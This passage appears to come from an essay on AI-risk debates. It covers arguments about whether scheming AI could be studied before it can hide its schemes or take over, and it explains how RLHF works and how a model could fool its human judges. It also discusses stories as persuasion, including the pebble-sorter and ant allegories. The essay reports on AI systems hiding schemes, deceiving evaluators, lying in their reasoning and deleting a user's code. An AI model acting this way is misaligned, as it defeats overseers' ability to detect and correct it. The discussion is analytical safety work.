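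Another commenter described a case that would be harder for Barak. Suppose AIs above a certain level of ability can always hide their schemes but cannot take over until they reach a much higher level. Researchers could catch and study scheming only in AIs below the first level, but their methods would have to work all the way up to the second. If an AI near the first level stopped scheming after retraining, researchers could not tell whether they had cured it or only made it slightly better at hiding. The commenter still expects that researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but thinks the work could easily go badly, especially if they are in a hurry.

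Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but he thinks researchers can still gain useful insights from current models, even if they learn that the problem is getting worse and that they have no good solution. He also mentioned a study he had worked on that found some tendency towards scheming in existing models. This supports his side, since those models could evidently scheme before they could hide it completely. But researchers can only count the schemes they detect. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists three open questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle and perhaps cannot. One of them is what will happen before the first superhuman system.

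Even gradual progress may be too quick to give people much time to learn. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the face of Mount Everest is continuous, yet nobody would want to ski down it. He was discussing the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AIs would go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. If it takes six months to build a version, find its faults and correct them, those four years allow eight rounds of improvement. That is much better than a single attempt, but aircraft designers had decades to improve their designs.

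Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' minds. One critic offered two alternative conditions. The first was that models almost never fail safety tests that are within their abilities, and almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete a user's code or encourage a delusion. He argued that if companies cannot manage this in the easy cases, we have little reason to trust their plans for the hard ones. The second was that researchers completely understand the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019. Researchers could check either condition, which partly answers the complaint by Barnett and colleagues that no evidence could count against the pessimists. But the critic admitted that meeting these conditions would probably not change his overall view.

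Another reader asked Barak, one of the optimists, to predict the least worrying event that would lead to a pause in development. That is a fair question for anyone who hopes to learn by building. The reader took little comfort in companies' voluntary policies, since companies can change any policy that becomes too inconvenient.

### What the sparrows could do while they wait

If practising on an owl is so much more informative, the sparrows at home might be wasting their time. The philosopher Toby Ord considered this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which is about threats to humanity's whole future. He thinks that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will be like and what would help. Scronkfinkle could spend years designing a perch for an owl and then see the flock come home with an eagle's egg. Similarly, someone might spend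 ten years making one kind of AI safer, only to learn that the danger lay elsewhere or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

Ord also sees several reasons to start early. A group heading in the wrong direction gains more by correcting its course sooner. Skills and good organisation are worth more to people who have longer to use them. Early work can also lead other people to do more work later, and Ord thinks an hour spent attracting people to a cause could produce a hundred extra hours. Finally, some research has stages that people must complete in order, so adding researchers at the end will not speed it up much. Ord was least certain about this reason because the business examples he knew took a couple of years at most.

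He concluded that people should first choose the right problems, build their abilities and recruit others, and leave most specialist research for later. He thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. This depended on having plenty of time. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among a group of leading researchers. If human-level AI arrives much sooner, the nearsightedness is less of a problem, and an early recruit has fewer years to be useful.

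Much of the preparation that Ord favoured does not require an owl. Neither does some of the work in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which lists tasks that people can do only before AI begins to improve very rapidly, such as reforming slow-moving institutions and agreeing on how to share power afterwards. The sparrows could decide who may give the owl orders without knowing how to train it.

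Ord made exceptions for some early technical research, for example when it would show whether a risk was credible or would make the subject respectable enough to attract other researchers. The best-known research of this kind came out only three years later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train machines to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define, such as scrambling an egg. An engineer who tries to define a score for good scrambling will probably choose one that a robot can maximise without making anything a person would want to eat. They linked this difficulty to recent worries about machines whose objectives do not match our values, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

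Their solution was an early form of the method companies now use to train chatbots, but people chose between pairs of video clips instead of pairs of answers. Each clip showed a second or two of a program attempting a task, such as playing a video game. The scoring system, called the reward predictor, learned from these choices while the program was training, so the predictor kept improving as people compared new clips.

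The predictor turns its scores into a guess about which clip the person will prefer. If it gives the clips total scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that the person will choose the first is

e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95 per cent. They trained the predictor until its predictions fitted the choices people had made.

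They tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. The human judges had only a sentence or two of instructions, took three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and spent between half an hour and five hours on each task. They saw less than 1 per cent of what the program did. The program still learned most of the tasks without access to the real score, and on some it did better than a program trained on that score. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to reward directly. Continued feedback during training was important because it stopped the program from exploiting mistakes in the reward predictor.

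Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported the use of this technique on GPT-3, a large language model that did not exist when Christiano and colleagues did their work. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably, and human evaluators judged their answers more appropriate.

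Researchers practising on video games worked out how to steer a kind of machine that nobody had yet built, which should encourage the sparrows. This also complicates Barnett and colleagues' account of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI did find and fix many problems after releasing its models, but one of its main tools for fixing them came from earlier research partly motivated by worries about misaligned machines. That research also used working AI systems, so it does not show that anyone could have invented the method by thought alone. Making a model follow its users' instructions also makes it more useful, so research on taming AI may lead more people to try to build powerful systems.

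Human feedback can be useful on both small and large systems and still fail on one that could defeat its makers. The method depends on judges who can tell good behaviour from bad. Anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed on its feet, but nobody could tell from a short clip whether a machine's plan for running an economy was good. A machine that could fool its judges would earn high scores for it, and training would make it better at fooling them. One of Barak's critics thought people could have predicted this failure without any experiments, because judges will vote for the answers they like rather than the true ones. Barak agreed that present methods will not be enough for much more powerful systems and that researchers need to develop new ones, but he still expects them to have several chances to get it right.

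## How well do the stories teach, and can a story count as an argument?

Readers can favor a story because they like it rather than because it is true, just as human judges may do with an answer. Several commenters on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* called it brilliant or fantastic but disagreed about what it meant. One commenter wrote "I doubt it!" after asking whether everybody had understood it the same way.

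### What readers took from the pebble story

Allan Crossman read the story as a warning to engineers not to count on a machine finding the right values by itself. He supposed that Yudkowsky had made this point before but found the story "more forceful". His comment is the best evidence in the thread that the story taught someone something the earlier essays had not.

Other readers concluded from the story that morality is relative. One said it seemed to imply that the Heap Relativists were right, and the last commenter liked its "subtle reminder that morals and values are relative". Yudkowsky intended nearly the opposite, but the mistake is easy to make. The Relativists are the only characters who warn against the AI, so a reader who agrees with the warning may adopt their philosophy too. A reader also has to notice the prime numbers to see that the Relativists are wrong about the heap of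 91, and at least two commenters missed the primes at first. One of them saw the pattern only when somebody else mentioned it, and felt that this must somehow support Yudkowsky's point but couldn't say how.

Some readers thought the sorters should find their rule and program it into the machine. One who took this to be the main point admitted it "went right over my head at first". A commenter called Yvain concluded that our moral judgements were no more arbitrary than the statement that a number is prime, but that it was arbitrary which morality our species had. He recommended that the sorters use something like *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Someone else pointed out that such an AI would presumably go on sorting pebbles, and took this as a sign that the proposal could go badly wrong.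 Another commenter had assumed it would mean the proposal was working well.

The reader who strayed furthest from Yudkowsky's purpose decided that human goals must look as trivial to an advanced AI as pebble-sorting looks to us. This reader asked whether someone stranded among Neanderthals would be wrong to go on developing greater intelligence instead of trying to preserve them, and concluded that people should stop trying to make AI friendly and build it as quickly as possible, before humanity destroyed itself. The sorters also rush to build their AI at the end of the story. Others replied by asking what standard would make such a machine better than us.

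Yudkowsky leaves room for all these readings because he never states a lesson. His narrator reports the sorters' opinions without judging them and ends with their question about why the trend would break. Readers have to work out which opinions are mistaken. Doing so may help them remember the answer, but some will reach the wrong one.

Comments like these show that a reading is possible, but not how common it is. Most people who read a blog post never comment, and readers who gave up in confusion would leave no record. People who disagree also have more reason to write than people who agree. Many of the commenters had been following Yudkowsky's series, so they already knew the arguments the story illustrates. Newcomers would probably find it harder to understand. Bostrom's fable appeared at the front of a printed book, with no comment thread.

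One commenter suggested moving the pebble story to the start of the series, because the questions it raised would help readers understand the answers that came later. That would be a good use for the story if readers went on to read those answers.

The story has often appeared without them. Kaj, a reader who was writing a book in Finnish about developing technologies, asked to include a translation, which is on pages 190 to 192. In January 2023, the YouTube channel Rational Animations released an animated version that reads the text word for word. The channel welcomed debate but asked viewers who already understood the story not to spoil it for others. About ninety posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum also link to the story, the latest from February 2026. These links mostly show that one community uses it as a common reference.

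### Do stories persuade better than arguments?

Researchers have compared stories with arguments on more familiar subjects, such as giving to charity. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, gave online participants a story, a philosophical argument, both, or a neutral text such as a passage from a school physics book. In most of the experiments, they then told participants they had a 10 per cent chance of winning $10 and asked how much of it they would donate if they won. One of the stories was about Mamtha, a ten-year-old whose family lived in slavery at a sand mine until a charity helped to rescue them. One of the arguments, in the style of the philosopher Peter Singer, was that we ought to prevent bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as important.

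Schwitzgebel's blog post *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022) describes an early result. People who read either the physics text or the argument offered about $4 on average, while those who read Mamtha's story offered about $5. Adding the argument to her story made no detectable difference.

Arguments did better in later experiments, which had about 200 to 300 people in each group. Across the four experiments in the published paper, people who read any of the stories tended to give about $1 more than people who read a neutral text, but so did people who read some of the arguments. Matthew Lindauer, who, with Singer, had won a contest for the most effective argument, thought the original comparison put arguments at a disadvantage. In a comment on the blog post, he pointed out that Mamtha's story was full of particular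 details, unlike the argument. The argument also came with extra text that contrasted giving with buying a $20 restaurant meal, which might have made readers feel scolded. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree about the details and accepted that the extra text might have put people off.

A later paper, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, reports two larger studies. In the first, with 2,161 people, five promising arguments raised donations by about $1. In the second, 8,982 people each read one of 90 arguments. The arguments worked better if they mentioned children, described the specific effects of a donation, or emphasised that a small cost could bring a large benefit. Answering objections helped less. The features that helped are common in charity stories too, so choosing between a story and an argument may matter less than how vividly the writer shows what is at stake. *Comparing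 the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020) likewise found that rational and emotional appeals could both increase giving.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pools 77 experimental comparisons involving films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, with 24,380 participants in total. In 63 of them, researchers compared people who had followed a drama with people who had received no message or an unrelated one. The dramas shifted attitudes, beliefs and behaviour by about 0.24 standard deviations on average. If answers follow a bell curve, the average audience member was further in the intended direction than about 59 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, and the field estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

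The other 14 comparisons tested stories against plain messages with equivalent content. Stories seemed to do somewhat better, but Rahmani and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. They suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract an audience. This would fit the pebble story, since an animated version of it would draw more viewers than an animated definition of the orthogonality thesis.

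Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, reviewed 14 studies in which people received a single story or a single non-narrative message. The stories influenced attitudes and intentions more, both immediately and after a delay, but the two kinds of message changed beliefs equally well. This is discouraging for the pebble story, which is mainly meant to change the belief that a clever enough machine will be good.

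Stories do seem to change beliefs when compared with a weaker alternative. Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (2016) found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it, across 37 studies with 7,376 people. That correlation accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in what people believe. The results were mixed on whether it mattered that a story was fictional.

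The medium may matter as well. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a review of 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found that stories had a small persuasive effect overall. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. The animation might persuade more people than the blog post if these results also hold for philosophy, which is far from certain.

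Researchers often attribute the power of stories to *transportation*, the experience of becoming absorbed in a story. People who notice that someone is trying to persuade them tend to think of counterarguments, but absorbed people may not. This is useful for a vaccination campaign but a problem for a philosophical story, which ought to make readers reason more carefully. One commenter on the pebble story was so absorbed that the thought of an AI making heaps of 8 produced "genuine horror and revulsion". A reader who feared AI for that reason would have adopted the sorters' prejudice and learned nothing about machines. But this commenter went on to ask whether humans were any more enlightened than the sorters.

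None of these researchers tested the pebble-sorters or the sparrows, or asked what people believe about intelligence and morality. A simple experiment could test the pebble story. One group would read it, another would read a plain explanation of the same length, and a third would read about physics. Everyone would then say whether a much smarter machine would probably have better morals, once that day and again a month later. The first two groups would also write down the point of what they had read. Otherwise, the experiment would count it as a success when readers became more worried about AI because they had concluded that morality is relative.

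### Hidden premises

Even if stories persuade, they may be a poor way to argue. Barnett and colleagues complain that nearly every chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* either opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that one of its three parts is entirely about an imaginary AI called Sable. In the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, they count roughly 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but effectively no experimental research. They say that the stories are ambiguous and that Yudkowsky and Soares do not state their premises clearly, which leaves critics unsure what to reply to. They think the book's methods are closer to theology than to science, partly because it offers no theory that data could refute.

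The comments under the pebble story support the complaint about ambiguity. The complaint about premises fits some allegories better than others. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* uses cigarettes to explain the usual form of an argument from analogy. In this example, governments regulate cigarettes, which may do more harm than good, and AI may also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI too. The argument depends on AI and cigarettes being alike in the ways that matter, a premise that a speaker can easily leave out.

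The sparrow fable depends on the premise that the people building AI are in the flock's position. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly, or to be easy to correct, can agree that Scronkfinkle's advice is right for the flock and still see no need to follow it.

Yudkowsky doesn't need data to make his point, because he is attacking a piece of reasoning, and an imaginary case is enough to show that it can fail. Barnett and colleagues use the same method when they describe the coworker with the homemade cookies. Predicting what real machines will want, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their book, requires data.

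The commenter who defended the story by comparing it to the trolley problem also said that it would have failed if readers had suspended their disbelief entirely, because they would have attended to the plot instead of the ideas. Research on transportation suggests almost the opposite advice for writers who want to persuade, which is to draw readers in as deeply as possible. But keeping readers slightly outside the story helps them check an inference, and a nuclear war over 1,957 pebbles is absurd enough to do that.

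### Humans who serve ants

A storyteller can also state the thesis and the assumptions before the story begins. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer does this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI. He argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it were willing to obey, because it would have options that no human had thought of and that our concepts would fit badly. Conitzer is human, so he cannot give a direct example of such an option. Instead, he imagines that ants have somehow gained the power to decide what humans care about, and asks whether the ants could use it well.

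He does not explain how the ants managed this, and he sets aside whether making humans serve them would be right. He admits that the comparison is "very much broken" in one respect, because ants and humans both evolved, while people build AI. By "aligned" he means that the humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it. He then presents seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants under different arrangements.

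In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and joyfully spear anteaters. They never develop science, so they don't know what to do when the ants begin dying in large numbers. The humans in the second memoir are freer to act as they like, and they like killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this because they cannot conceive of an anteater farm.

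The next three memoirs describe restrictions that might prevent this, but in each one a fungus kills ants. Humans who are allowed to study the world only in their free time identify the fungus but do nothing new about it. Humans who are allowed only to give advice can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infectious disease to them. Humans who are allowed to act only in ways that ants would recognise lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal treatment.

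Conitzer gives the humans much more power in the last two. In one, they regard the Ant Hill as sacred and spread across the galaxy to protect it from diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun, so the ants are well guarded but can never leave Earth. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, much as Yvain wanted the sorters' AI to do for the sorters. After some controversy, the Council decides that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the offer would no longer be much like an ant.

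Because he changes the rules a little at a time, readers can see which rule leads to which failure. Bostrom's fable has only one flock, so it doesn't allow this comparison. He also raises a problem that would remain if Scronkfinkle's were solved. Even if the sparrows learned to tame an owl perfectly, they would probably ask it to help with the nests, and it might do so faithfully while the chicks died of a disease it knew how to cure.

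Conitzer still chooses what happens in his memoirs, and he made the argument easier by choosing ants. No human could teach an ant about infection, but people can learn a great deal, especially with help. He considers this objection and thinks something important would probably remain beyond us. As some evidence, he mentions that people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its development. The example is weaker than he needs, because people who find quantum physics baffling can still use it to build lasers and decide what to do with them, whereas the ants cannot decide anything about an antifungal.

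He also allows that some of the outcomes might be acceptable. A colony whose humans can only lead infected ants away is probably better off than a colony with no humans, and people might settle for a superintelligence that cured some diseases and left others alone. He suggests that many alignment researchers have a weaker machine in mind, such as one that is better than us at engineering but understands the world less well in some ways, and that their methods may be right for that machine.

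Conitzer asks readers to tell him about any mistaken detail that would significantly change what a memoir implies, and says he would be very interested in a kind of alignment that avoided all the problems he describes. His chapter contains no more data than the parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But critics can tell which premise to attack, because Conitzer repeatedly says he is discussing a machine that is to us roughly what we are to ants.
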